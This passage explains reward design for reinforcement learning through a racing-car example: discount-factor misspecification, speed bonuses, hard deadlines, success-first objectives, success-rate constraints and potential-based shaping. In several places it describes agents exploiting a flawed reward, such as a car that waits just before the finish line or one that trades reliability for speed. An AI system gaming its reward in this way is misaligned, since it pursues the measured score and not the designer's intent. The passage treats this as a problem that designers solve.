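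If a program infers a person's reward from their behaviour using even a slightly wrong discount factor γ, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one, as measured by a STARC distance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a broad class of such programs.

### Choosing a repair

For the lap, the reward that passed the checks gives a speed bonus only if the car finishes. The size of the bonus limits how much reliability the agent can give up for speed. With a bonus of at most 0.4, a success is worth between 1 and 1.4, so a plan that succeeds less than 1/1.4, or 71%, as often as another can never beat it by being faster. The quick plan succeeds only 63% as often as the careful one, so it earns less on average at any speed. Measuring the bonus against a fixed reference time, rather than the training limit, keeps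 the value of each second saved the same when the limit changes.

A hard deadline is simpler. The agent receives 1 for finishing in time and 0 otherwise. With a deadline of 60 steps, the careful plan averages 0.95 and the quick plan 0.60. With a deadline of 40 steps, the careful plan earns nothing. A hard deadline suits a task where late work is worthless, but it gives the agent no reason to finish well ahead of time. It also encourages last-minute risks, as with the car in the queue, unless failure carries a separate penalty.

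Designers may want to rank policies by success first and use speed only as a tie-breaker. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in general, no single number calculated from two scores can rank every policy this way. If success rates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, a fixed bonus for speed will outweigh some of the differences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that a best policy can still exist for such a goal even though no expected reward expresses it. These results are compatible with Ayoub and colleagues' finding that a γ close enough to 1 puts success first, because they assumed a finite set of policies, and a reward can pick out the best policy without ranking all the others correctly.

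Keeping the objectives separate avoids the obstacle. The designer might ask for the fastest policy that finishes at least 95% of its laps, and raise the penalty for failure during training whenever the success rate falls below that level. This target is easier to explain to a customer than a bonus of 0.4, but measuring the success rate takes many runs. With 400 laps, an estimate near 95% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The agent also has no incentive to finish more than 95% of its laps, and may learn to go faster at the expense of failing up to 5% of them.

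Potential-based shaping solves a different problem, which is that rewards given only at the finish are slow to learn from. The designer chooses a potential Φ for each situation, such as the fraction of the lap completed, and adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward at each step. In a task without end, the potentials cancel except for the one at the start, so every return from the same starting point shifts by the same amount. The shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that it also preserves the ranking of all other behaviour from that start. With γ = 0.99, a car that waits at 98% of the lap loses 0.0098 per step, and over an endless wait these losses cancel exactly what it gained on the way there.

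In tasks that end, the designer also has to set the potential to 0 at the end of the episode. Otherwise a car that crashes halfway after 25 steps keeps 0.99²⁵ × 0.5, or about 0.39, as a reward for partial progress. The shaping term must also use the same γ as the learner. Even with both in place, shaping doesn't change how the original reward ranks policies, so a car rewarded for progress divided by steps would still wait just before the line.
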